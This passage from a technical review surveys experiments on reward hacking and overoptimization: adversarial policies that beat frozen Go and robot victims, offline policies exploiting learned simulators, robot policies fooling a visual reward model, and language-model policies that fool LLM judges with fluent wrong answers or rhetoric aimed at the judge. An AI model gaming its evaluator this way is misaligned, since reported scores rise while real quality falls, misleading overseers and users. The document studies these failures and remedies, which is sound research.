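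Developers can also give the policy *credit for abstaining*, a fixed reward for declining to answer. If approval earns 1, rejection 0 and abstention 0.3, the policy maximizes its expected reward by answering only when its chance of approval exceeds 30 per cent. This discourages gambling on the evaluator's uncertainty, but it also discourages correct answers that the evaluator rarely recognizes. It does not discourage a bad answer that the evaluator approves 95 per cent of the time.

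The table shows the incentive each treatment creates. Whether a real policy follows that incentive depends on how large the errors are, how often the policy already produces the relevant outputs, and how long training lasts.

| Treatment of doubt | What happens to the score | Direction of the incentive | Likely failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored | The raw score stands | Toward outputs with large, recurring errors; away from them if the scores are correct posterior means | Proxy reward rises without a real gain |
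| Resolved favourably | Whatever the evaluator cannot check counts as good | Toward doubt | Hidden failures and skipped work |
| Penalised | The score falls as estimated uncertainty rises | Away from the doubt that the evaluator reports | Confident misses, excessive caution and costly proof of good work |
| Escalated | A stronger evaluator decides the unsure cases | Toward doubt for good work that the usual evaluator undervalues; away from it for bad work | Confident misses that never reach the stronger evaluator |
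| Met with credit for abstaining | Declining to answer earns a fixed reward | Away from questions on which approval is unlikely | Needless refusals, while confident misses still pay |

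## Experiments in games and simulated control

The theorem that an imperfect evaluator almost always misranks some policies doesn't establish whether training would find them. Experiments in games show that it can. Researchers freeze a trained player, the *victim*, and use reinforcement learning to train an opponent against it. The opponent is an *adversarial policy* if it wins by provoking that victim's particular mistakes instead of playing well. The victim has to assess the situations its opponent creates, and the opponent earns reward when those assessments are bad, although the victim is not itself a grader.

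### Robots that win by falling over

In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) trained adversaries to beat frozen policies, called victims, in two-player contests between simulated robots. In one contest, a humanoid runner has to get past a blocker and cross a finish line. The victims had learned by *self-play*, in which a system trains against copies of itself, for 680 million to 1,360 million time steps. Each adversary trained for 20 million, less than 3 per cent as many. It could play unlimited games against its victim but had no access to the inside of the victim's network, and it was rewarded only for winning.

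An ordinary blocker stopped the runner in 47 per cent of games. The adversarial blocker stopped it in 86 per cent, without ever standing up. It lay on the ground in contorted positions, and the runner fell over without being touched. To confirm that the posture was responsible, the researchers fed the runner a constant false reading of the blocker's position. This blinding made the runner worse against an ordinary blocker, to which it now lost 78 per cent of games, but it beat the adversary in 99 per cent.

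Unfamiliarity explains only part of this. Gleave and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the activity of the victims' networks in normal games and measured how unusual it became against other opponents. The adversaries produced the most unusual activity, but opponents that moved at random came close, and a random blocker won less than 1 per cent of its games. A detector based on distance from the training data would have flagged both kinds of opponent, though only the adversaries were dangerous. The adversaries' training had found the particular unfamiliar inputs that led victims to act badly. The study did not measure the victim's estimate of its chances of winning, so it is unknown whether the runner's network was uncertain.

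### A Go program that was sure and wrong

The simulated robots were not especially capable, and a better player might not have had this weakness. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) tested this on KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go-playing program. KataGo's neural network suggests moves and estimates the probability of winning, and a search then explores possible continuations. The number of *visits* measures how much KataGo searches for each move. The researchers estimate that at 4,096 visits it is already much stronger than the best human players.

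These adversaries had more access than the robots did. They could run KataGo's network on any position, though they couldn't read its weights, and they used the network in their own search to predict KataGo's replies. KataGo did not learn during the contest. The adversaries trained against early versions of KataGo first and moved to stronger ones as their win rate rose.

The *pass-adversary* played against KataGo running without search and won 99.9 per cent of its games. Training it took 0.13 per cent of the compute used to train KataGo. It won by creating positions where KataGo passed too early, ending the game while behind. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo won 1.2 per cent, but after its last move in every game it estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5 per cent. On average, it predicted a win by about 135 points when it was one move away from losing by 86.

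The adversary's own network put the adversary's chances of winning at 98.6 per cent, close to the true figure of 98.8, so these positions were not inherently hard to judge. Wang and colleagues conjecture that KataGo misjudged them because they were so unlike the games it had played against itself.

The researchers then blocked early passing with a hand-written rule and repeated the training. Training the resulting *cyclic adversary* took about 14 per cent of the compute used to train KataGo. The adversary won 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits (with the rule switched off) and 72 per cent of 50 games at ten million visits, but it loses to human amateurs. It wins by getting KataGo to form a large group of stones in a closed loop, a shape that rarely occurs in normal play and that KataGo wrongly treats as safe. KataGo's estimated chance of winning stayed above 99 per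 cent for most of a typical game, and often fell sharply only one move before the adversary captured the group.

KataGo was therefore confident but wrong. In each of ten games that KataGo lost, a Go expert on the team identified the last position from which it could still have won. KataGo chose a losing move in all ten positions with 1,600 visits, but found a winning move in eight of them with 500,000. Deeper search worked as a stronger evaluator, but a rule that reserved it for positions where KataGo was uncertain of the outcome would probably have skipped most of these.

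The adversary also adapted to a victim that searched more. In a sample of its wins against KataGo at ten million visits, KataGo made its decisive mistake an average of 8.4 moves before the capture, compared with 6.4 moves when an earlier version of the adversary faced KataGo at 1,600 visits. KataGo therefore had to look further ahead to see the danger. In five positions from games that KataGo lost at a million visits, it still chose a losing move with a billion visits.

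Some of what the adversaries learned was specific to one network. As the pass-adversary trained against the latest KataGo, its win rate against an older and weaker version fell to about 22 per cent. The weakness with loops was more widespread. Without further training, the cyclic adversary won 6 per cent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs, so an ensemble of separately trained programs could share this weakness. A Go expert on the team learned the method from game records and won 14 of 15 games against a highly ranked KataGo bot.

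### Repairs and new adversaries

KataGo's developer responded by adding positions with loops to its training. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested whether this defence and two others held. The KataGo network from December 2023 no longer lost to the original cyclic adversary. They then trained a new adversary against that network, with the same kind of access to a fixed victim and 6 per cent of the victim's training compute. It won 91 per cent of games when KataGo used 512 visits, a setting at which KataGo still plays above human level. This *gift adversary* exploits an unrelated weakness by getting KataGo to give away two stones needlessly. The adversary's win rate drops sharply once KataGo uses more than about 1,000 visits.

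The developer added examples of this attack too, and the gift adversary then won none of 200 games against the network of May 2024. But another cyclic adversary beat that network in 56 per cent of games at 65,536 visits. The researchers also ran nine rounds of alternating attack and repair on a copy of KataGo. A newly trained adversary still won 81 per cent of games against the resulting network at 512 visits, but only 4 per cent at 4,096. Replacing KataGo's type of neural network with a transformer did not remove the weakness either. The repairs worked well against known attacks and often made new ones harder to find.

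| Adversary | Access to the fixed victim | Training relative to the victim's | Win rate | Victim's estimate before losing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot blocker (Gleave and colleagues) | Its actions | Under 3% of the time steps | 86% | Not measured |
| Pass-adversary (Wang and colleagues) | Its network's outputs | 0.13% of the compute | 99.9%, no search | Above 99.5% chance of winning |
| Cyclic adversary (Wang and colleagues) | Its network's outputs | 14% of the compute | 97.3% at 4,096 visits | Above 99% for most of the game |
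| Gift adversary (Tseng and colleagues) | Its network's outputs | 6% of the compute | 91% at 512 visits | Not reported |

The evidence that victims are confidently wrong therefore comes mainly from Wang and colleagues' two adversaries. Tseng and colleagues add one milder case, a hand-built position in which the transformer program gave the losing side an average winning chance of 79.9 per cent at 512 visits. When they moved one stone to break the loop, the estimate correctly fell to 1.7 per cent.

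An incident during the gift adversary's training is closer to the case of a policy and its own grader. To save time, the researchers stopped very long games and scored the board as it stood, which is an unreliable guide to who would have won. The adversary learned to prolong games, and 59 per cent of them reached the limit. The researchers worried that it could collect wins in positions it would have lost if play had continued. When they counted every stopped game as a loss, the share fell to 22 per cent, and when they made stopping worse than any ordinary loss, it fell to zero. The policy had sought doubtful scores only while they were rewarded.

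### Policies trained inside a learned simulator

A policy can also exploit errors when it has no opponent. In *offline* reinforcement learning, the policy learns only from a fixed set of recorded experience, such as when trial and error on patients or in traffic would be dangerous. In one common approach, developers use the records to train a simulator to predict what follows each action, then train the policy inside it. The simulator becomes part of the evaluator because its predictions determine how much reward a course of action appears to earn.

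Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, point out that such a simulator gets less accurate further from the recorded data, and that a policy may exploit the inaccurate regions. Offline, no new experience corrects these errors. The researchers express the overestimate as

$$\eta_{\text{sim}}(\pi)-\eta_{\text{true}}(\pi)=\gamma\,\bar{\mathbb{E}}\big[G(s,a)\big]$$

Here η is the total reward that policy π earns, in the simulator or in reality, and γ is a discount factor slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. G(s, a) is the amount by which the simulator's predicted next situations are better, on average, than the real ones after action *a* in situation *s*. The bar marks a discounted sum over the steps that the policy takes in the simulator. Errors in situations the policy never visits therefore don't affect the gap between simulated and real reward, but a policy that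 seeks out errors in its favor widens that gap at every step.

MOPO's remedy is to train on a penalized reward,

$$\tilde r(s,a)=r(s,a)-\lambda\,u(s,a)$$

where u(s, a) estimates the simulator's error. If *u* is never smaller than the actual error and λ is large enough, the penalized total can't exceed what the policy would earn in reality, so raising it raises a guaranteed minimum. The guarantee is expensive. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ at 0.99, the theory sets λ at 99, so an error of just 0.01 in the predicted probabilities costs 0.99, nearly the most that one step can pay.

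The practical version estimates the error from the variance that the learned simulator itself predicts, and this estimate is not guaranteed to cover the actual error. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an overview of the field, describes disagreement within an ensemble as the typical measure in this family of methods. Either measure can be low where the simulator's predictions are wrong.

MOPO outperformed the same kind of training without the penalty, both on standard offline benchmarks and on two tasks that required behaviour different from what the data showed. This supports the idea that unpenalized policies had been drawn into unreliable regions, though better final scores are only indirect evidence of where the policies went. In an early test by Yu and colleagues, unpenalized training still clearly beat a standard method that used no simulator. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model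 Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) later combined MOPO's penalty with PPO to train policies for real robots.

### Agents paid for surprise

Reversing the sign of the penalty should make a policy seek out what its model predicts badly. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents in 54 environments, mostly video games, rewarding them only for errors in their own predictions of what would come next. The agents often made good progress, because reaching new parts of a game produces prediction errors.

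The researchers then put a television in a simulated maze where the agent also earned a reward for reaching a goal. One of the agent's actions changed the channel at random. Because the agent could not learn to predict the next channel, changing it kept earning a reward for surprise long after the corridors had become familiar. With the television present, agents learned to reach the goal much more slowly, although some reached it reliably after long enough training.

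The noisy television experiment shows that a policy can find unpredictability and stay with it when rewarded for doing so, but it is not evidence that policies seek unpredictability without that reward. The uncertainty was also aleatoric. A reward based on disagreement among several predictive models would stop drawing the policy to the television once all the models had learned that the channel is random.

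### Robots scored by a visual reward model

*CRITICHACK* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied robot policies whose reward came from a learned grader. The main grader, Robometer, takes eight images of a robot's attempt and estimates the probability that the robot carried out the instruction. In the main task, the robot has to open the middle drawer of several. A *wrong-object failure* is an attempt that opens the upper drawer instead. The simulator records which drawer moved, which provides a reference measure that is not available to Robometer.

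The researchers trained the same starting policy with PPO against different rewards, for 5,040 attempts per run, and tested each trained policy on 512 fixed starting conditions. Before PPO training, the policy succeeded 17.2 per cent of the time and opened the wrong drawer 14.1 per cent of the time. They also tested simulation-trained policies on a physical robot arm, with 120 trials per reward.

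| Reward used in training | Change in success (points) | Change in wrong-object failures (points) | Wrong-object failures on the physical robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | – | – | 8.3% |
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 | 24.2% |
| RoboReward-8B, another visual reward model | +5.9 | +11.6 | Not tested |
| The simulator's record of task completion | +13.9 | +1.6 | 10.0% |
| Robometer on corrected images | +14.1 | +1.9 | 10.8% |

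Training on Robometer thus produced about 9 points more wrong-object failures than training on true completion (95 per cent interval 5.4 to 13.0). The policy also became better at the task, so a developer who watched only the success rate would have seen an improvement. Robometer's accuracy would have looked reassuring as well, because it scored a random success above a random failure 85 per cent of the time. When the failure was a wrong-object one, however, it scored the success higher only 54 per cent of the time, barely better than chance.

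The exponential formula for the ideal policy under a KL penalty explains why both outcomes grew. Let *p*(*c*) be the share of attempts with outcome *c*. When optimization is weak (β is large), the formula gives

$$\frac{\partial \log p(c)}{\partial(1/\beta)}=\mathbb{E}[r\mid c]-\mathbb{E}[r]$$

with both averages taken over the starting policy's attempts. An outcome becomes more common if it scores above average, whether or not it scores above success. Robometer gave successes 0.64 on average, wrong-object failures 0.61 and all attempts together 0.32. The remaining failures, mostly attempts that achieved little, must therefore have averaged about 0.18. Training replaced those low-scoring failures with successes and wrong-object failures alike.

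The rule needs only the starting policy's attempts, so the researchers could use it to make predictions before training. In a second task, the robot had to stack a red cube and ignore a decoy. The starting policy chose a cube by its position, so stacking the decoy competed directly with stacking the target, and the rule compared the scores of those two outcomes. It flagged one of three arrangements. Training on Robometer raised wrong-object stacks from 20 to 69 per cent in that arrangement and eliminated them in the other two. The predictions were correct in all nine studies, and the researchers had made seven of them before training.

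The researchers based their repair on the same rule. After each simulated attempt, they returned every object the instruction had not named to its original place, rendered the images again and scored the new images with Robometer. Opening the wrong drawer then earned little reward, and training no longer made it more common. In the stacking arrangement where Robometer had failed, wrong-object stacks disappeared and success rose from 19 to 82 per cent.

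This is good evidence for drift, because the rule predicted which mistakes would grow without assuming anything about what the policy represents. It is weaker evidence about uncertainty. Robometer gave wrong-object failures a middling average score of 0.61, but its average for real successes was hardly higher, so a penalty for middling scores would have reduced both. RoboReward-8B gave both outcomes an average of 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 1, so its scores for failures were closer to confident errors. With both graders, the policies moved toward mistakes that scored about as high as successes.

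### From a fixed opponent to a grader

The Go adversaries were rewarded for winning games, so their reward was accurate for most of their training. KataGo's mistakes were part of the task, and players too weak to beat amateurs could only beat KataGo by exploiting a blind spot. In contrast, a policy that exploits its reward model has an inaccurate reward, and it could have earned a high score by doing the work well. The robots in Luo and colleagues' experiments could gain reward either by succeeding or by opening the wrong drawer, and training increased both.

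The game researchers also designed training to find a weakness. Wang and colleagues started from a random network, let it query the victim, and raised the difficulty in steps. A language model in ordinary training starts out competent, usually has a KL penalty, and receives scores only for outputs it happens to produce, so it may never reach a blind spot as remote as KataGo's. But the absence of exploitation early in training is weak evidence of safety. The cyclic adversary made little progress for a few hundred GPU-days before it abruptly found a strategy that also worked against deep search.

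A frozen victim resembles a frozen reward model, which doesn't adapt however long training probes it. But Wang and colleagues report KataGo's confidence in games against fully trained adversaries, not during the adversaries' training. While training, an adversary might have gone straight to positions that KataGo confidently misjudged, or it might first have gone through positions that KataGo was unsure about.

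## Experiments that check a trained policy against a more trusted score

When a language model's reward goes up during training, its answers may have improved, or it may have found answers that the evaluator overrates. To find out which, researchers save copies of the model as it trains on the proxy reward, score each copy's outputs with both the proxy and a more trusted reference reward, and compare how the two scores change.

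### The overoptimization curve

The design in this form goes back to *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Human ratings would have cost too much for the number of measurements needed, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. It compared 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used most of these comparisons to train smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized language models of the GPT-3 type against each proxy and scored the results with the large model.

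They optimized in two ways. One was reinforcement learning with PPO, mostly without a KL penalty. The other was *best-of-n sampling*, in which the policy stays as it is and writes *n* answers, and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. Let *d* be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. (For best-of-n, the usual formula for the divergence is log n − (n−1)/n.) The reference reward then followed

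$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

where *R* is the gain over the starting policy, in standard deviations of the reference score. Roughly, α sets how fast the policy improves at first, and β how quickly the proxy's errors eat into the improvement. Both depend on the method and the proxy.

If α is 1 and β is 0.2 for best-of-n, the reference reward peaks at *d* = 2.5, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 1,400 answers. The gain there is 1.25. Choosing from 60,000 answers gives a higher proxy score but a gain of only 1.16. Under the reinforcement-learning formula, the peak is at *d* = e^(α/β − 1), so a small change in β can move it far. If α/β rises from 2 to 2.5, the peak moves from 2.7 to 4.5. Gao and colleagues arrived at the best-of-n formula from data up to *n* = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted their results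 up to 60,000.

Larger proxies had a smaller β. In reinforcement learning, α hardly depended on the proxy's size, so a larger proxy let the policy go further before the peak, and the peak was higher. More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Training on four times as many comparisons gave a clearly better result, but going over the same comparisons four times changed nothing.

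Two other findings are more surprising. A policy with 6 billion parameters did not exploit the proxy more than one with 1.2 billion, as measured by the gap between proxy and reference reward, and its reference reward peaked at almost the same distance. A KL penalty acted like early stopping and did not raise the reference reward at any given distance, though Gao and colleagues suspected that this result was sensitive to their training settings.

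They found no equally clean rule for the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one, with a reference model of 70 billion parameters and proxies trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. In their theory, which treats the quality of possible answers as normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the achievable gain is at most about

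$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\log(pM)\}}$$

where *K* is the permitted KL divergence, *M* the number of comparisons and *p* the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Either the amount of optimization or the information in the data sets the limit, whichever is smaller. The highest reference reward in their experiments did grow roughly with the square root of log *M*. That is slow. If the gain followed this rule exactly, 500 times as many comparisons would raise it by about 40 per cent. Aouad and colleagues tested the rule by selecting and reweighting sampled answers, without training a policy, and for their smallest proxy a plain logarithm fitted about as well.

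Overoptimization also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studies methods that train the policy directly on preference data. The reinforcement-learning formula also fits these methods' results, with GPT-4's judgments of the answers as the reference.

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in the reference reward mainly to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, a reward model may learn that longer is better without limit, and the policy will keep lengthening its answers after this has stopped helping. They reached this explanation because the random errors behind the optimizer's curse cannot by themselves explain why the reference reward falls instead of levelling off. When quality and error are independent and normally distributed, a higher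 proxy score still means a better answer on average.

On this interpretation, the policy drifts into regions where the evaluator lacks data. But the evidence is the shape of the curve, which could also bend downward because of an error the proxy had already learned from familiar answers. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and warned that the curves might not hold for models that can.

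### Judges that see no answer key

Math problems provide a better reference than a second reward model, because researchers can check the policy against an answer key withheld from the judge. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) did this on grade-school word problems with two Qwen2.5 policies, of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. The judges were eight open models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Each was given a problem and a proposed solution and asked whether the final answer was correct. The reward was the judge's probability of "Yes", rescaled to match how often the starting policies' answers were right. Wang trained twelve policy–judge pairs with GRPO, two to four times each, for 150 to 250 steps without a KL penalty.

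An answer counted as accepted if its score passed a threshold, which Wang set for each pair before training so that the judge accepted 80 per cent of correct answers. The main measure is the *fooled fraction*,

$$h=\frac{\text{FPR}-\text{FPR}_0}{1-\text{FPR}_0}$$

where FPR is the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts and FPR₀ is that share before training. At *h* = 0 the judge does as well as it did at the start, and at *h* = 1 it accepts every wrong answer.

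The table orders the pairs by the judge's AUC before training, which is the chance that the judge scores a random correct answer above a random wrong one. Acceptance and accuracy are for 200 held-out problems, before training and at step 150. The fooled fraction is for steps 101 to 150.

| Judge | Policy | Judge's AUC | Answers accepted | Answers correct | Fooled fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
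| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.5B | 0.885 | 0.47 → 0.58 | 0.33 → 0.33 | 0.37 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.5B | 0.873 | 0.66 → 0.78 | 0.61 → 0.61 | 0.41 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.5B | 0.844 | 0.57 → 0.91 | 0.33 → 0.25 | 0.82 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.5B | 0.842 | 0.60 → 0.88 | 0.33 → 0.30 | 0.67 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.5B | 0.829 | 0.59 → 0.94 | 0.33 → 0.21 | 0.85 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 1.5B | 0.808 | 0.69 → 0.90 | 0.61 → 0.59 | 0.65 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.5B | 0.762 | 0.60 → 0.91 | 0.33 → 0.11 | 0.83 |
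| OLMo 2 1B | 0.5B | 0.759 | 0.62 → 1.00 | 0.33 → 0.02 | 0.99 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.5B | 0.740 | 0.68 → 1.00 | 0.33 → 0.09 | 0.98 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 1.5B | 0.702 | Not recorded | 0.61 → 0.47 | 0.98 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1.5B | 0.697 | 0.65 → 0.93 | 0.61 → 0.44 | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 1.5B | 0.677 | 0.78 → 0.99 | 0.61 → 0.43 | 0.97 |

Acceptance rose in all eleven pairs for which Wang recorded it. Under the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge, acceptance of the smaller policy's answers went from 0.57 to 0.91 while accuracy fell from 0.33 to 0.25. No pair's average accuracy ever rose more than 0.04 above its starting value. This differs somewhat from Gao's curve, in which the policy first improves. Here the policies exploited errors that the judge was making from the first step.

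Accuracy might have stayed flat only because the training recipe was too weak to teach anything, so Wang repeated the training with true correctness as the reward. The larger policy's accuracy then rose by 5.4 percentage points (95 per cent interval 1.3 to 9.6), which indicates that the judges had caused its flat accuracy. The smaller policy gained 2.2 points, which could be chance (interval −1.5 to 5.9), so its failure to improve under the judges is weak evidence about them. Its collapse under the weakest judge is stronger evidence, because with the true reward its accuracy was still 0.32 at step 150.

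A developer watching accuracy on the training problems could have missed all this, because the accuracy of the policies' sampled answers rose in eleven of the twelve pairs. For the smaller policy under the 3-billion-parameter judge, it rose from 0.24 to 0.39. In the four pairs that Wang examined, most of the rise came from the policy producing its most probable answer more consistently, though that answer was not correct more often.

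Two other studies found the same pattern with other training methods and larger models. In one, *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026), Qwen3 models judged their own answers and learned from the verdicts. The judge's pass rate rose from 0.72 to 0.94 while accuracy stayed near 0.20. When the reward was instead exact agreement with the answer key, accuracy rose by about three points and the judge's verdicts did not inflate.

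Accuracy was that low because Zhou made the policy answer with little reasoning. This left more room for a gap between pass rate and accuracy, since only wrong answers can be wrongly accepted and the gap therefore can't exceed the policy's error rate. When the policy could reason at length, its accuracy started at 0.84 and the gap came to only 0.09. Chance also plays a part, as only three of five runs with a Gemma model inflated the judge's verdicts.

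*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) used much more capable models, with a policy of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class judged by the weaker Flash Lite. Accuracy on competition-style mathematics first rose to about 73 per cent, then declined while the reward kept rising, as in Gao's curve. The policy came to rely on rhetoric addressed to the judge. Although the judge was frozen, its written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

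Wang's policies developed nothing of that kind. The accepted wrong answers were fluent, ordinary solutions with a mistake. One adds up the pictures three children drew, gets every intermediate step right, and then gives 5 + 8 + 28 as 31 instead of 41. The strongest judge scored it 0.82. In 220 accepted answers, the first error was most often a wrong plan (127 cases), followed by an arithmetic slip (54) and a misread quantity (28). The policies already wrote answers like these before training, and selection only had to make the accepted ones more common, so drift is a sufficient explanation.

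### Judge quality and the capability gap

Across Wang's twelve pairs, judges with a higher AUC tended to have a lower final fooled fraction. The rank correlation was −0.69 (interval −0.94 to −0.14), where −1 would mean that a higher AUC always went with a lower fooled fraction. Within each model family, the larger judge was also fooled less. Size was a poor predictor across families, since the fooled fraction for judges of 7 or 8 billion parameters ranged from 0.37 to 0.85.

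According to a rival explanation, the *gap account*, reward hacking depends on how much stronger the judge is than the policy. Kenton and colleagues write that hacking gets worse precisely when the judge is the weaker of the two, and weakening their judge further did speed it up. But weakening a judge lowers both its quality and its strength relative to the policy, so this result fits both explanations.

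Wang therefore chose two comparisons in which the accounts conflict, before training anything against the 3-billion-parameter judge. In the first, that judge had 6.3 times as many parameters as its policy, and the 7-billion-parameter judge had 4.9 times as many as its own. The gap account predicts that the smaller judge would last at least as long, but its fooled fraction reached one half after about 26 steps, compared with about 90 for the larger judge. The second comparison also went against the gap account. The judge with the bigger size advantage over its policy reached the same point after 19 steps, and the other after 37.

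This is decent evidence that a mediocre judge can be exploited even when it has a large lead over the policy, but it doesn't show that the gap is irrelevant. Twelve pairs are too few to separate the two explanations statistically. The only judge smaller than its policy could solve the problems about as well as the policy could, so Wang's experiments barely test the situation Kenton and colleagues have in mind, in which the policy is clearly more capable than its judge.

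### When the policy fools the reference too

Open-ended tasks such as essays have no answer key, so the reference has to be another model. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used gpt-oss-120b, a large open model from OpenAI, as the reference and trained smaller Qwen3 judges to reproduce its scores from 0 to 9. Some judges gave a score immediately, while others reasoned first, in a style learned by imitating the reference judge's reasoning. The researchers then trained three policies, of 4 to 8 billion parameters, for up to 1,200 steps.

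Every policy trained with a non-reasoning judge ended up severely reward hacking. The training judge's scores rose, mostly to the maximum, while the reference judge's scores dropped. With larger judges, the reference scores peaked higher and fell later, but neither larger judges nor a KL penalty prevented the drop.

Policies trained with the 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges seemed to do far better. The reference judge's scores for them rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps, then much faster, and did not decline afterwards, which would indicate success under the experiment's design.

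When Liu and colleagues read the outputs, they found them adversarial. A Llama 3.1 policy with 8 billion parameters no longer did what users had asked, and its outputs instead contained material that led judges to rate them highly. All of the more than 100 outputs that the researchers inspected followed this pattern. Rewriting the reference judge's instructions to target it did not help, even after several attempts. The outputs also persuaded a judge from outside the experiment. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, a public benchmark, GPT-4.1 preferred them to a baseline model's answers about 90 per cent of the time, which placed this small policy above Gemini 2.5. (The policies built on the other two models did not do as well there.)

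After step 700, then, the policy found outputs that both the training judge and the reference judge overrate. The judges may share this error because the training judge learned to imitate the reference judge's reasoning. Policies trained with reasoning judges that hadn't done so produced outputs that only the training judge overrated. Yet on a fixed test set, the two kinds of 4-billion-parameter judge agreed with the reference almost equally well (85.9 and 85.1 on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement). The study doesn't establish whether the late jump was the start of a strategy, because it didn't vary what the policy believed about its judge, and selection during training could have produced the same outputs gradually.

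A rising reference reward therefore indicates real improvement only if the reference doesn't share the proxy's errors. Judges often share errors, even in mathematics, which also limits what an ensemble of them can catch. After Zhou's training, a Gemma judge not used in the training accepted 92 per cent of the policy's wrong answers, up from 76, and a Llama judge accepted 57 per cent, up from 48. Wang saw weaker transfer, with a Llama judge accepting very few of the wrong answers that the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen judge had accepted. An answer key is the safest reference, but the program that reads the answers can still make mistakes. Of 300 answers marked wrong that Wang rechecked, 17 were right.

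### Whether the evaluator was unsure

These experiments establish that policies concentrate on outputs that the evaluator scores too highly. But plotting proxy reward against reference reward doesn't show whether the evaluator was uncertain about those outputs. The curve would look the same whether the policy had moved to outputs where the evaluator was uncertain or to ones where it was confident and wrong.

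Wang's examples give a partial view of the judge's confidence, because the reward was a probability. The judge could accept an answer without being confident in it. For the smaller policy and the 3-billion-parameter judge, the acceptance threshold was only 0.24. Wang printed one randomly chosen accepted answer for each of the twelve pairs, and their scores range from 0.29 to 0.88, with half between 0.45 and 0.56. Many of the early gains may therefore have come from answers on which the judge was close to undecided. But twelve answers are very few, and ten of them come from the first 61 steps, so they don't show where the scores ended up. In one case, which Wang selected by hand, the judge scored two wrong answers to a problem 0.15 and 0.32 before training, and scored a wrong answer to the same problem 0.68 at step 22.

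Results from Liu and colleagues' non-reasoning judges suggest that, by the end of training, the policies were producing outputs that the judges overrated with high confidence. The reward was the average of the ten possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gave each one. This average can approach the top score of 9 only if the judge puts nearly all its probability on 9. An average of 8.9, for instance, requires a probability of at least 90 per cent on 9. Most of these policies reached the maximum reward while the reference judge rated them poorly, so the training judge's probabilities showed almost no uncertainty about scores that were far too high. The outputs may still have been far from the judge's training data, which its probabilities would not reveal.

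The two studies' results could be explained by a policy that first earns reward from answers the judge is unsure about, then from answers it confidently approves. A reward that rises with the judge's probability would encourage that order. But the studies used different tasks, judges and policies, and neither tracked the judge's confidence in bad answers throughout training.

Zhou found that a Qwen3 judge with 4 billion parameters accepted 72 per cent of the trained policy's wrong answers, even when told to recompute each answer and reject it if uncertain. When the judge had to write down its own answer before comparing, it accepted only 1.2 per cent, and its own answers were right 97 per cent of the time. The judge had the knowledge it needed, but seeing the proposed answer kept it from using that knowledge, so this was not epistemic uncertainty in the usual sense. An uncertainty estimate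 based on how unfamiliar the problems were would probably have missed these errors.

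## Experiments that measure and penalise a reward model's uncertainty

The most direct test for drift toward uncertainty is to measure how unsure the reward model is about the policy's outputs as training proceeds. Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) did this with a policy that summarizes Reddit posts in *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*. They also trained the policy with a penalty on uncertainty, a method they call UP-RLHF, so readers can compare runs with and without the penalty.

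### Uncertainty during training

The evaluator was an ensemble of five reward models that shared one language model of about 350 million parameters. Each member added its own small set of trained weights, a technique called *LoRA* (low-rank adaptation) that needs far less memory than five full models. Members built this way tend to resemble each other, so the researchers also rewarded differences between the members' added weights. An answer's uncertainty, *u*, is the standard deviation of its five scores. The reference reward came from a separate 6-billion-parameter model, which had also labelled the ensemble's training data.

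Without the penalty, the policy was rewarded with the average of the five scores, and it overoptimized. The ensemble became less sure about the policy's outputs as the policy moved away from its starting point, and the reference reward eventually fell. With the penalty, each output earned

$$r-\beta_2\,(u-\bar u)$$

where *r* is the average score, ū the average uncertainty of all outputs so far, and β₂ the strength of the penalty. An output of average uncertainty keeps its score, and a less uncertain one gains. In these runs uncertainty stayed within a moderate range and the reference reward no longer fell. The proxy reward ended lower than it had without the penalty.

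Two other papers reported the same rise in uncertainty. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (Zhang, Ton and colleagues, 2024) used a different measure of uncertainty and larger models, with 7 billion parameters each for the policy and the reward model. The researchers scored the policy's outputs every 10 steps, and uncertainty generally rose as the gap between proxy and reference reward widened. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) compared how separately trained reward models ranked the same outputs. The rankings agreed less as the policy's training went on, especially when the KL penalty was weak.

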